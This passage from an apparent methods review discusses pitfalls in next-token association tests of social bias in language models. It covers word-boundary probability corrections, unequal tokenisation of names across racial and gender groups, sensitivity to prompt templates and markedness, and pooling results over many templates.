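| Probability that "ette" comes next | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "Ann", corrected | 0.0028 | 0.0016 |
| "Annette" | 0.0010 | 0.0060 |

Mentioning Paris makes "Ann" 43% less likely. Without the correction, the probability of "Ann" appears to double, entirely because the increase for "Annette" is counted towards it.

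If the probability that the name ends were the same after both prompts, the error would cancel in a comparison of log probabilities. The correction therefore matters most for short names that are also the start of longer ones, and for cues that make the longer name more likely. The denominator is the same for every candidate after a given cue, so it can't change their ranking.

Applying the correction requires deciding what ends a word. Pimentel and Meister point out that B depends on whether punctuation counts as a boundary. For names it should, because otherwise "Ann" followed by a comma, or by the "'s" in "Ann's", would not count as "Ann". The correction also depends on where the candidate appears. After an opening quotation mark, as in RPAM's template for phrases, a name starts without a space, so the denominator has to include tokens that don't begin with a space. Pimentel and Meister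 give a similar adjustment for the first word of a text.

They say the correction needs no extra computation, because a program that scores running text has already computed both sums. The same is true of a test that runs the model separately for each name, provided the run includes the name's last token. But a test with single-token names does need extra computation. Without the correction, one run per cue covers the whole list. With it, the model also has to process each name to give the probability that the name ends there.

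The measured effects of the correction are small, but they come from research on reading. Pimentel and Meister used word probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict how long people take to read each word. On four English datasets, the correction improved the probabilities' contribution to the prediction by between 0.2% and 8%. Few of the improvements were significant for a single model, but they were consistent across models. The correction also slightly weakened the link between a word's length and its predictability. Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier studies with the correction, and it did not overturn the conclusions of either.

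Oh and Schuler found that the correction made the fit to reading times worse on two of the same datasets. They suspect that the two papers disagree because they used different statistical models. Their second experiment used sentences that mislead the reader at first. The correction reduced the extra reading time that GPT-2's probabilities predicted for the words just after the misleading part. They expect the correction to have the largest effect where a model assigns a low probability to a word boundary.

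An average over running text is a poor guide to the error for a list of first names. Most words in a text don't begin another likely word, but "Ann", "Jo" and "Christ" (in "Christina") can, depending on the tokeniser. The ending probability for each name on the list is worth checking before treating the error as negligible.

### Several splits of the same name

A tokeniser always splits a given string in the same way, but the model can also produce the string from other tokens. It could write "Ann" as one token, as "An" and "n", or as "A" and "nn", and each sequence has some probability. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) gives the full probability as the sum over all of them:

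$$P(\text{name} \mid c) = \sum_{s \,\to\, \text{name}} \; \prod_{i} p(s_i \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

The sum covers every sequence of tokens that spells the name. The number of sequences grows exponentially with length, so an exact calculation is usually infeasible for a long text, but it is feasible for a single name. A seven-letter name has six places where it can be split, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 ways to split it, and fewer if some of the pieces are missing from the vocabulary. The program computes a joint probability for each split, applies the word-ending correction, and adds up the results.

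The standard split probably accounts for nearly all of a name's total probability in most cases, because it is normally the only one the model sees in training. Leaving out the other splits can only make a score too low, whereas averaging over tokens can make it too high. The shortfall would cancel in a comparison of log probabilities, as other errors that stay the same across cues do, though a name with an unusual spelling might be an exception. Summing over the splits for a few such names would show whether the standard one is enough.

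## Unequal tokenisation of names across groups

The joint probability gives the correct score for a split name, but it doesn't make a list of split names comparable with a list of single-token names. If a tokeniser splits one group's names more often than another's, any difference in how the model handles split and whole names looks like a difference between the groups.

Suppose a model treats two groups alike but gives every single-token name an association of 0.30 with pleasant words and every name split into several tokens an association of 0.10 (the numbers are invented).

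| | Single-token names | Split names | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 8 names at 0.30 | 2 names at 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Group Y | 2 names at 0.30 | 8 names at 0.10 | 0.14 |

The means differ by 0.12 and the standard deviation over all 20 names is 0.10, so d is 1.2. That would count as a large bias against group Y, even though X and Y names that are tokenised the same way get the same score.

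### Which names get a token of their own

Tokenisers split names unevenly. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, against the tokenisers of 12 language models. Several models share a tokeniser, so there were eight distinct tokenisation patterns. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

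The comparison between groups covers 7,469 fairly common names for which at least 70% of bearers belonged to one racial or ethnic group and at least 70% to one gender. Among these, 47.2% of White-associated names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated names. The figures were 49.8% for male-associated names and 25.7% for female-associated names. The percentages span a wider range when names are grouped by both race and gender.

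| Names associated with | Women, at least one tokeniser | Men, at least one tokeniser | Women, all 12 | Men, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander people | 35.6% | 57.3% | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic people | 16.7% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Black people | 12.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| White people | 35.1% | 64.8% | 5.0% | 14.9% |

Rarer and longer names are more likely to be split, which could explain some of the difference between groups. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a name is a single token in at least one tokeniser from its frequency, length, race and gender together. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that a name is a single token in at least one tokeniser divided by the chance that it isn't.

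| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, one standard deviation higher (log scale) | 2.94 | 2.74–3.15 |
| Length, one standard deviation longer | 0.51 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Black rather than White | 0.42 | 0.36–0.50 |
| Hispanic rather than White | 0.47 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander rather than White | 1.55 | 1.26–1.91 |
| Male rather than female | 3.36 | 2.98–3.78 |

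If a White-associated name has a 50% chance of being a single token, its odds are 1. A Black-associated name of the same gender, frequency and length would then have odds of 0.42, or about a 30% chance.

The frequency in this regression is the number of people with the name, whereas tokenisers are built from text. A name with few bearers can still be common in text if it also belongs to a president or a city. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, instead counted how often 3,757 names occurred in reconstructions of four models' training data. In the reconstruction for GPT-2, the median count was 13,593 for White men's names, 12,138 for Black men's, 2,142 for White women's and 1,034 for Black women's. The rank correlation between a name's frequency in the text and whether it was a single token ranged from 0.63 to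 0.84, depending on the model.

How often names appear in text probably accounts for part of the odds ratio for gender. Whether it explains the odds ratio for race is less clear, since Black and White men's names were about equally common in Wolfe and Caliskan's list. The difference in tokenisation matters for a bias test whatever its cause.

### When the name is the candidate

Splitting a name into several tokens lowers the name's own probability. The best causal evidence is the estimate by Lesci and colleagues that splitting lowers it by a factor of about 2.7 in their largest models. In a 57-million-parameter model, the effect fell sharply over the first 2,000 training steps, then grew slowly until training ended at step 50,000. It was about the same at 850 million parameters as at 340 million. Current models are far larger, so the factor for them is unknown, but these results give no reason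 to assume that scale removes the effect.

A constant penalty cancels when a test compares the same name across cues. But Lesci and colleagues found that the log probability of a split string also varied much more across contexts. If the extra variation is noise, it widens the standard deviation and makes d smaller. If context systematically affects split names more, it could create a bias. Suppose pleasant cues raise the log probability of single-token names by 0.4 and of split names by 0.6. The group with more split names would then look more pleasant. Lesci and colleagues studied English strings in general and measured the spread over ordinary text, so their results don't show whether the extra variation would be noise or bias for names in a template.

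### When the name is in the prompt

If the name is the cue and the candidates are single-token words such as "joy", the test needs no joint probability, but the model still has to combine the name's tokens. To examine how well models do this, Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name "Taylor" and replaced it with each name in their study. The vectors for rare names changed less from sentence to sentence than those for common names, and they moved further from the model's initial vectors. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model relies on the few contexts in which a rare name appeared in its training data.

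They found less evidence that rarity makes a name score as unpleasant. In BERT, the rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness among non-White names was 0.49 with WEAT's lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but −0.02 with lists of eight words. In GPT-2, the only GPT-style decoder-only model they tested, the correlation was close to zero with both sets of lists. The pleasantness scores used cosine similarity, which is unreliable in GPT-2, so a next-token test might give a different result.

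In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the effect of a name's length in tokens from the effect of the race and gender associated with it. They chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and token count, and put them into multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each name, they measured how often the model chose a wrong answer that contained a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or about 3.4%. They repeated this for 736 words, and the resulting rates formed each name's profile.

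An and Rudinger then tested whether a rule could tell two groups of names apart by assigning each profile to the nearer group average. If the model treated the groups alike, the rule would be right about half the time. For BERT, it was right nearly every time for most pairs of groups. It separated Black from White women's names when all of them were single tokens, so race matters even when token count is fixed. It also separated names of the same race and gender that had different token counts, but this result is harder to interpret because the design didn't hold frequency fixed and names with more tokens are usually rarer. The results for GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

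### Matched pairs of names

Nayeem and Rafiei went further by matching names on frequency as well. They paired names within the same racial and gender group. One name in each pair is a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and all three models split the other into two or three tokens. They scored every possible pair in each group by a weighted sum of the differences between its names, where a lower score meant a closer match. The difference in the logarithm of the number of bearers had a weight of 1, and the difference in length had a weight of 0.25. Differences in the proportion of bearers who belong to the racial group, and to the gender, each had a weight of 1.5. A different first letter added 0.25. They kept the 25 closest pairs in each of eight groups, then used half of the 200 pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to produce the results.

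The prompt describes a decision, such as choosing a student for a fellowship, gives the same evidence for every name, and ends with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". The score is a weighted sum of the adjectives' probabilities:

$$S(\text{name}) = \sum_{a} w_a\, P(a \mid \text{name})$$

The weights come from a published sentiment dictionary. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. In the medical task the signs are reversed, so "worried" has a positive weight and a high score means more concern about the patient.

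The paper mostly studies adjective probabilities computed from a layer partway through the model, where single-token names scored higher than names split into several tokens on all four tasks. It also reports the same score at the output, which is what a next-token association test uses. Each entry below is the average score of the single-token names minus that of the split names, over three models.

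| Task and quality | Intermediate layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, promise | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring, competence | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Medical assessment, concern | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending, trustworthiness | 0.051 | 0.081 |

At the output, the fellowship gap is indistinguishable from zero and two other gaps have changed sign. The intermediate averages also depend heavily on one model, because the fellowship gap was 0.366 in Qwen, 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral. The output results are more consistent across models, at least for hiring. In a follow-up with eight models, seven gave split names the more favourable adjectives for hiring, and six did for the fellowship.

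Tokenisation could therefore hide a bias as well as create one. Tokenisers split Black-associated names more often, so if the hiring pattern holds for other prompts, splitting would raise those names' scores and hide part of any bias against them. On lending, splitting would exaggerate a bias in Qwen and Llama but not in Phi-4, where the gap is reversed. Researchers can't correct for this by assuming that splitting always lowers a name's score.

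Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text, so they don't claim that tokenisation causes these differences. Matching names on the number of bearers doesn't solve this, because tokenisers reserve tokens for strings that are common in text. If two names have equally many bearers, the single-token one has probably appeared in text more often, and the model may have learned different things about it for that reason alone. In another experiment, they shifted the models' vectors for a name towards a trait such as competence, and this changed a later choice between two candidates. This shows that the models use this information, but not that they have it because names were split into several tokens.

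A causal test would compare models trained on the same text with and without certain names in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of compute. A test that needs less compute would use the cutoff method of Lesci and colleagues to compare the adjectives that follow names just inside and just outside the vocabulary.

Chinese names allow another approach, because the same name can be written in the Simplified script of the mainland or the Traditional script of Taiwan. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, asked 11 models to pick an employee from lists of ten Mainland Chinese and ten Taiwanese names. Most models favoured the Taiwanese names. When the researchers used only three names, each written in both scripts, most models favoured the Simplified versions.

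Most of the tokenisers split Simplified names into fewer tokens than Traditional ones, which would fit a preference for names with fewer tokens. But Breeze, a model built for Traditional Chinese, also favoured the Simplified versions, even though its tokeniser splits them into more tokens on average. Changing the script also changes the characters and how common they are in the training text, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences.

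### A study that found no effect of token count

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 300,000 choices from five small open-weight models. Each prompt contained a sentence with a blank, such as one about someone celebrating a 45th birthday, and asked which of two names fitted best. The models tended to choose women's names, names typical of the 1980s rather than the 2010s, and names that were more popular or more associated with White people. Names the models chose often and names they chose rarely had about the same average number of tokens. Bhetwal and colleagues concluded that token count was not relevant and left it out of their statistical model.

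This is evidence against a large effect in choices between common names. It is weaker evidence about association tests, partly because all the names were among the 500 most popular for their gender and decade, so few can have been split into many tokens.

The comparison of averages could also hide an effect of token count. The models favoured popular names, White-associated names and women's names. The first two groups tend to have fewer tokens and the third tends to have more, so the differences in token count may have cancelled out. Including token count in the statistical model alongside popularity, race and gender would have tested this.

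The task also matters, because both names were already in the prompt and a model that had written the first piece of a split name could copy the rest. In an association test with names as candidates, the model has to predict every piece of a name that is not in the prompt.

### Choosing names for a test

The simplest remedy is to use only single-token names, as Drechsel and Herbold did, but this excludes most names and keeps a much smaller share of some groups' names than of others'. Requiring names to be single tokens in all 12 tokenisers would keep about 214 of the 1,433 White men's names in Nayeem and Rafiei's sample, but only about 12 of the 879 Black women's names. A test of one model can keep more names because they need to be single tokens only in that model's tokeniser.

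Even these counts overstate how many names are usable, because they include names stored in any of eight combinations of capitalisation and spacing, while most templates need a capital letter and a space in front. GPT-5's tokeniser stores 13,575 of the full set of names in at least one of the eight forms, but only 6,769 in the form most templates need. The remaining names are also unusually common in text, so a model that shows no bias on them may still treat the group's rarer names differently.

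Matching on frequency and length keeps more of the names. The frequency should come from text, as in Wolfe and Caliskan's counts, because the number of people with a name is a poor guide to how often the model has seen it. A bias test also has to match names between groups, whereas Nayeem and Rafiei matched within them. But to match Black women's names with White men's names, a researcher has to pick the most common Black women's names and the rarest White men's names, so neither list is typical of its group.

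A good compromise is to give every group the same mix of single-token and split names, as An and Rudinger roughly did. In the invented example at the start, using five single-token and five split names in each group would give both groups a mean of 0.20 and a d of zero. Token counts differ between models, so researchers have to rebalance the lists for each tokeniser. "Nancy" is one token in BERT, but GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy" when no space comes before it.

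Reporting each name's token count takes little effort and lets readers check whether single-token and split names give the same result, although it doesn't correct any difference. Token counts can also help to explain a weak score. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) measured stereotypes about social groups in the Indian state of Goa in five BERT-type models. In English, the models that split the groups' names into more pieces had lower stereotype scores (r = −0.82). Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in how much Indian text they were trained on. Still, a score near zero for a heavily split list may mean that the model has learned little about the words, rather than that it is unbiased.

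Control names can measure the effect of splitting directly. These are extra names from the same group, matched on frequency, that differ in token count. If g is the average score of single-token controls minus that of split controls, and p_X and p_Y are the shares of single-token names in the two groups, then

$$\text{corrected difference} = (\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y) - (p_X - p_Y)\,g$$

In the invented example, this gives 0.12 − (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.20 = 0. Nayeem and Rafiei's results suggest that such an estimate can also apply to new names. They subtracted the average gap in one half of their pairs from the gap in the other half, which reduced the fellowship gap from 0.131 to 0.004 and the lending gap from 0.051 to 0.014.

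Those figures come from intermediate layers, so an association test would need its own estimate at the output for each model and template. The formula also assumes that splitting a name has the same effect in both groups. In Nayeem and Rafiei's data, the fellowship gap was about three times as large for women's names as for men's, so estimating g separately for each group and adjusting each group's mean would be safer.

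Whether to correct for unequal tokenisation depends on the purpose of the test. As An and Rudinger point out, showing that tokenisation causes unequal treatment would not make the treatment fair. Someone whose name is split into several tokens and who gets a worse reference is harmed whether the model reacted to race or to how the name was split. To estimate how a model treats people, a researcher should therefore use names as they occur in the population, split or not. To test whether the model associates race itself with pleasantness, the researcher should hold token count and frequency fixed.

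## How much the wording of the prompt changes the result

A next-token score can change with the prompt even if the names and attribute words stay the same. Hodel and colleagues compared RPAM with human ratings using both of their templates, which shows how large the difference can be. The list template puts the target word in a list of associated words, and the quotation template puts it in a quoted sentence, "This is [TARGET]". Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, first for the list template and then for the quotation template.

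| Human ratings | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words | 0.78 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.74 |
| Pleasantness of one word | 0.71 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.72 |
| Pleasantness of five words combined | 0.44 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.79 |

The two templates differ most on five-word combinations with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chat-tuned model, where the correlation is 0.44 with one template and 0.77 with the other. The comparison uses only about 80 combinations, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the approximate 95% confidence intervals, 0.24 to 0.60 and 0.66 to 0.85, don't overlap. On the base version of the same model, the correlation is 0.79 with both templates.

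Hodel and colleagues recommend the list template for single words, but in the first two rows it does better only on the chat-tuned model. On GPT-2, whether RPAM beats the best earlier result for word similarity, 0.66, depends on the template. A template that does better on one model may also do worse on a larger model of the same family. For single-word pleasantness, the quotation template has the higher Pearson correlation on the small GPT-2 (0.85 to 0.79) but the lower one on the largest GPT-2 they tested (0.84 to 0.88).

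### Meaning, form and naturalness

The templates differ in several ways at once, so these results can't show which difference is responsible. The quotation template changes the meaning by referring to a sentence instead of a word, and it changes the form by adding quotation marks. It also produces more natural text for some cues than for others. "This is health" is passable English, but "This is wasp" lacks an article. If one group of cues fits the sentence better than the other, the test may measure grammar as well as attitudes.

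To separate these influences, a researcher has to change one thing at a time, for example by adding only quotation marks to the list template. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) does this systematically for bias tests that use questions. It uses every combination of three headers, three instructions, three footers and two orders, which gives 54 versions of every prompt.

Even a space at the end of the prompt can change the result. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes a model that completes the proverb when given "In the kingdom of the blind, the". With a space after the final "the", the model writes something else, because the space is normally part of the next token. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that the evaluation program lm-eval avoids this problem by moving the space from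 the end of the prompt to the start of the answer it scores. An association test can do the same with its candidates.

This remedy depends on spaces between words. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that in languages where spaces don't reliably separate units of meaning, prompts often end partway through a token, which makes the continuations much worse. Hodel and colleagues expect RPAM to be fairly easy to extend to other languages because it needs only two prompts. For languages without such spacing, though, the translator would also have to check how every candidate joins the template.

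Changes of meaning can have large effects on next-token probabilities. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six chat-tuned models with prompts about physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache. One prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear" and another began "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind when I hear". Other versions turned the sentence into a question. They looked up the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", with related forms such as "him" counted in, and compared two prompts by

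$$\text{difference} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} |P_1(g) - P_2(g)|$$

where P₁(g) and P₂(g) are the shares of pronoun g under the two prompts. If "he" falls from 0.7 to 0.3, "they" rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and "she" stays at 0.2, the difference is 0.4, which is the share of probability that moved.

For most of the models, the average difference was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, although it had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The changes consistently made "they" more probable and "he" less probable. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the scores changed significantly and some reversed.

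Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned to respond differently to text that resembles a bias test. Part of the shift may have a simpler cause, since choosing a gendered pronoun is a different task from choosing any word. Either way, a template for an association test should not mention the group difference it is meant to measure. The results are somewhat encouraging for next-token scores, because the probabilities varied less between prompts than the pronouns the models chose. A small shift in probability can be enough to change the chosen pronoun.

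Questions that look interchangeable can differ in meaning. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) asked one model how many people hold a certain view, how many endorse it, and how common it is in public discussion. Over 15 items, the rank correlations between the three versions were only 0.18 to 0.47. Correlations over so few items are imprecise, but the version about public discussion also produced systematically higher scores, which makes sense because people often discuss views that few of them hold.

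### When naming a group makes a sentence unusual

A comparison between groups can be distorted when some sentences sound less natural than others, even if all of them are grammatical. English-language writers often mention that a president or a chief executive is Black or female, but seldom that one is White or male. Linguists call this pattern markedness, in which the default group is left "unmarked" and the others get a label. A template that names every group in the same way therefore produces ordinary sentences for some groups and unusual ones for others.

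Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, propose this as the explanation for a strange result. They inserted adjectives for six racial and ethnic groups into three sets of templates, which produced 3,300, 5,555 and 48,840 sentences. Some were statements about culture or heritage, some described a person, and the largest set described occupations, as in "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". They then trained 11 models, nine of them decoder-only, to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. For each group, they calculated how often a model wrongly called a sentence negative and subtracted the average over all the groups:

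$$\text{gap}(X) = \text{error rate}(X) - \text{mean error rate over the groups}$$

They did the same for sentences that a model wrongly called positive.

On the statements about culture and heritage, most models wrongly called sentences about White people negative significantly more often than average, and all models wrongly called them positive significantly less often. Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern. The gap between the highest and lowest group rates of wrongly negative answers, averaged over the three sets of templates, ranged from 2.0 percentage points in Llama 3 8B to 20.7 in Llama 2 13B. The White group had the highest or lowest rate in 58% of cases for wrongly negative answers and in every case for wrongly positive answers. With six groups, any one group would have the highest or lowest rate about a third of the time by chance.

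Kohankhaki and colleagues argue that the models' apparent prejudice against White people comes from how rarely writers label people as White. They found a similar pattern when they prompted decoder-only models to classify the sentences without extra training, so the training didn't cause it. Sentences that named heterosexual people, another group that writers seldom label, gave similar results, and those that named men gave somewhat weaker ones.

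This supports the explanation without proving it. Kohankhaki and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would require training a model from scratch on text that labels all groups consistently. The word "White" itself could also be responsible. The White group had a third as many sentences as the largest group, apparently because it was represented by a single adjective, which is also a colour. Markedness also doesn't explain the similar results for African Americans, whom writers do label. Those results could reflect real bias, and if the White group's error rate is artificially high, comparing the two groups would hide some of that bias.

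Kohankhaki and colleagues studied classification, but an association test can run into the same problem if its cues are phrases such as "White people". The label's effect would cancel on a logarithmic scale if it changed every candidate's probability by the same factor, but not if it raised the probabilities of unpleasant words more than others. That could happen if writers mostly call people White when writing about racial conflict. First names avoid the label but introduce the tokenisation problems. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO" to measure what the label adds, although the comparison is imperfect because "a CEO" can also refer to people who aren't White.

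### Older and newer evidence

*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) found that editing published templates without changing their meaning changed the bias scores, with effects ranging from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 90 bias tests that used prompts or templates and found that many did not make clear what they were supposed to measure.

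*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) tested 12 decoder-only models on multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes, using nine formats that differed in their instructions and in whether the answer letters were upper or lower case. On a scale from −100 to 100, the gap between a model's highest and lowest bias scores was between 13 and 34 points for questions whose text contained the answer. Adding four solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gap in ten of the models, but with those examples the gap was still larger than the average bias score in ten of the 12.

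Results from 2026 suggest that newer models are less sensitive to wording, though still not consistent. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, wording each question in five equivalent ways. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, at least one wording changed the answer. Some of these changes were not caused by wording. On a smaller set, three different wordings changed 10.5% of the answers, but asking the identical question three times changed 6.3%. Reading next-token probabilities directly avoids this variation between identical prompts.

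Changing the prompt's wording shifted each model's overall bias score by 5 to 14 percentage points but had less effect on the ranking of the models. Four of the five wordings reversed at most 3.6% of the pairwise comparisons in the combined ranking, and the fifth reversed 14.3%. Claims that one model is more biased than another are therefore safer than claims about how biased either one is.

Other recent work has found both stable and unstable results across prompts. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had a closed model rate the intelligence of people in 500 places and compared the ratings with infant mortality there. With place names in the prompt, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.90 however the researchers reworded the template. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) used five prompts to study quantization, which stores a model's weights less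 precisely to save memory. For many models, quantization appeared to increase biased answers with one prompt and reduce them with another. Rewording may affect strong associations less than it affects small differences, which would fit both results. None of this 2026 work measured word associations through next-token probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about tests like RPAM.

### Templates chosen on the test data

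When wording matters this much, a researcher who tries several templates and keeps the best one will tend to overestimate how well the method works. Suppose ten templates are equally good, and chance makes their measured correlations vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten measured correlations will be about 0.08 above the true value, on average.

Hodel and colleagues tuned RPAM's templates on GPT-2 with data that they later used to validate the method. This risks inflating the published correlations, but the effect may be modest. They didn't use the two Mistral models to choose the templates, and those models' correlations are about as high as GPT-2's. The film reviews they used as another check don't appear among the tuning data. They also reported the list template's results for single words, even though the quotation template did better on GPT-2.

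The tuning data also included the WEAT lists, which is a more serious problem because most of those lists test for stereotypes. If a template was kept because it produced large effects on names and gender, large effects on the same lists are weaker evidence that the model has learned those stereotypes. Researchers could avoid this by tuning the template on flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, where the expected results are undisputed, and only then applying it to names.

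### Pooling over many templates

A better defence is not to choose a single template at all. CEAT, which draws many contexts for each word and combines the resulting effect sizes, offers a model for this. *Mind Your Bias* already applied CEAT's way of combining results to the probability scores that Kurita and colleagues designed for BERT. For a decoder-only model, the procedure could look like this:

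1. Write the templates before looking at any scores. They should all ask the same question but differ in known ways, such as punctuation or sentence structure.
2. Compute the effect size d separately for each template, with a new prior for each one if the score needs a prior.
3. Estimate the standard error of each d by repeatedly resampling the target words, and square it to get the variance V.
4. Combine the effect sizes with a random-effects model, and report the spread between templates alongside the average.

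Step 3 differs from CEAT, which sets V to the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of d. That value can't serve as the variance of d because it depends on the units of the associations. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 would roughly double it but leave d unchanged.

Here is an example with five invented effect sizes for flowers and insects.

| Template | d |
|---|---|
| These words are associated: [TARGET] and | 1.2 |
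| These words go together: [TARGET] and | 0.9 |
| Two related words are [TARGET] and | 1.0 |
| These words are associated: "[TARGET]" and " | 0.2 |
| When people hear [TARGET], they think of | 0.7 |

Suppose that V is 0.08 for every template. Equal variances mean equal weights, so the pooled effect size is the plain average, 0.80. The squared distances from this average add up to 0.58, and dividing by four (one less than the number of templates) gives a variance of 0.145. The random-effects model attributes 0.08 of this to chance and the rest to real differences between templates:

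$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = 0.145 - 0.08 = 0.065$$

The standard deviation between templates is the square root of this, about 0.25. If effect sizes across templates in general are normally distributed around 0.80, about 95% of them would fall between 0.30 and 1.30. The average has a standard error of about 0.17, the square root of 0.145/5. With only five templates, all these figures are rough.

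The subtraction probably makes the spread look too small. It assumes that each template's chance error is independent, but all five templates use the same words, so an unlucky choice of words would shift all the effect sizes together. Adding templates therefore can't make up for a short list of names. Without the subtraction, the standard deviation is 0.38 and the range is 0.05 to 1.55, and these simpler figures are worth reporting too.

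The individual results can be more useful than the average. In the example, the first and fourth templates differ only in their quotation marks, yet their effect sizes differ by 1.0. This suggests a problem with the prompt's form, perhaps because the tokeniser splits many of the candidates when they follow a quotation mark instead of a space. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) recommends treating conflicting results as clues to the conditions under which a bias appears. The researcher should find out what effect the quotation marks have before deciding whether to keep the template with the lower result. Dropping it merely because its result is low would raise the average to 0.95 and bring back the selection problem.

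*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) used 12 prompts to test whether GPT-J prefers "-ity" or "-ness" in nouns formed from adjectives, adding up the log probabilities of each noun's tokens. The model's preference matched the more common form in its training text in 89.5% of cases, with a spread of 4.8 points between prompts. The spread was only 0.1 points for adjectives ending in "-less" but 9.0 for those ending in "-ic", so a single prompt would have been enough for the "-less" adjectives but could have been misleading for the "-ic" ones.

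Gan and colleagues measured how much varying the prompts improves a bias score when the number of answers is fixed. Error here means the difference from the average over their whole collection of prompts. With 200 answers per model, a score based on one template had an average error of 10.6 percentage points. Spreading the 200 answers over four kinds of prompt reduced the error to 6.3 points, and 18 kinds reduced it to 1.9. A broad sample was bound to come closer to the collection's average. Their prompts also varied in task, role and tone, so rewording a single template would probably help less.

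Pooling cannot remove a flaw that all the templates share. If something raised every effect size in the example by 0.5, the average would become 1.30 and the spread would not change. This may have happened in the results of Kohankhaki and colleagues. Their three sets of templates came from different sources and largely agreed, but all three named the group explicitly. A pool therefore needs templates that could fail for different reasons, including some that identify the group by first names and some adapted from sentences that people actually wrote.

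## Agreement with human word associations

Nobody knows how strongly a model actually links wasps with unpleasantness, so researchers check association scores against human data. Models learn from text shaped by the associations of the people who wrote it, so a score that works should mostly agree with that data. Hodel and colleagues validate RPAM on this basis.

Disagreement with human associations is harder to interpret. A method that rates wasps as more pleasant than tulips has almost certainly failed, but with social groups, the model may really differ from people. One of Guo and Caliskan's CEAT tests compares Mexican American women with European American men on traits that people associate with each group. The combined effect size was 1.51 for ELMo and −0.32 for GPT-2. GPT-2 may lack the stereotype, or CEAT may fail to detect it, and human data alone can't show which is true.

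Models differ from people even when both do the same task. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) compares people's answers with those of three models to the same 12,000 or so cues. The human answers come from Small World of Words, a project that asks people for the first three words that come to mind after a cue. After the researchers dropped answers that came up only once for a cue, each word had an average of 26 links to other words in the human data, 28 in Llama 3's, 20 in Mistral's and 8 in Haiku's. The social biases in the four sets of answers also agreed only partly. A method that found exactly the same associations in Haiku as in people would therefore probably be wrong.

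Models' individual answers can differ from people's more than their overall pattern of associations does. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people's answers varied more than models' answers. Yet relatedness scores computed from the models' answers matched human judgements nearly as well as scores computed from people's answers.

### Ten tests with the same expected answer

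In their first experiment, Hodel and colleagues ran the ten WEAT tests on GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All 30 effect sizes were positive, the direction expected from human studies. The effect sizes on GPT-2 Large were also positive and averaged 0.95.

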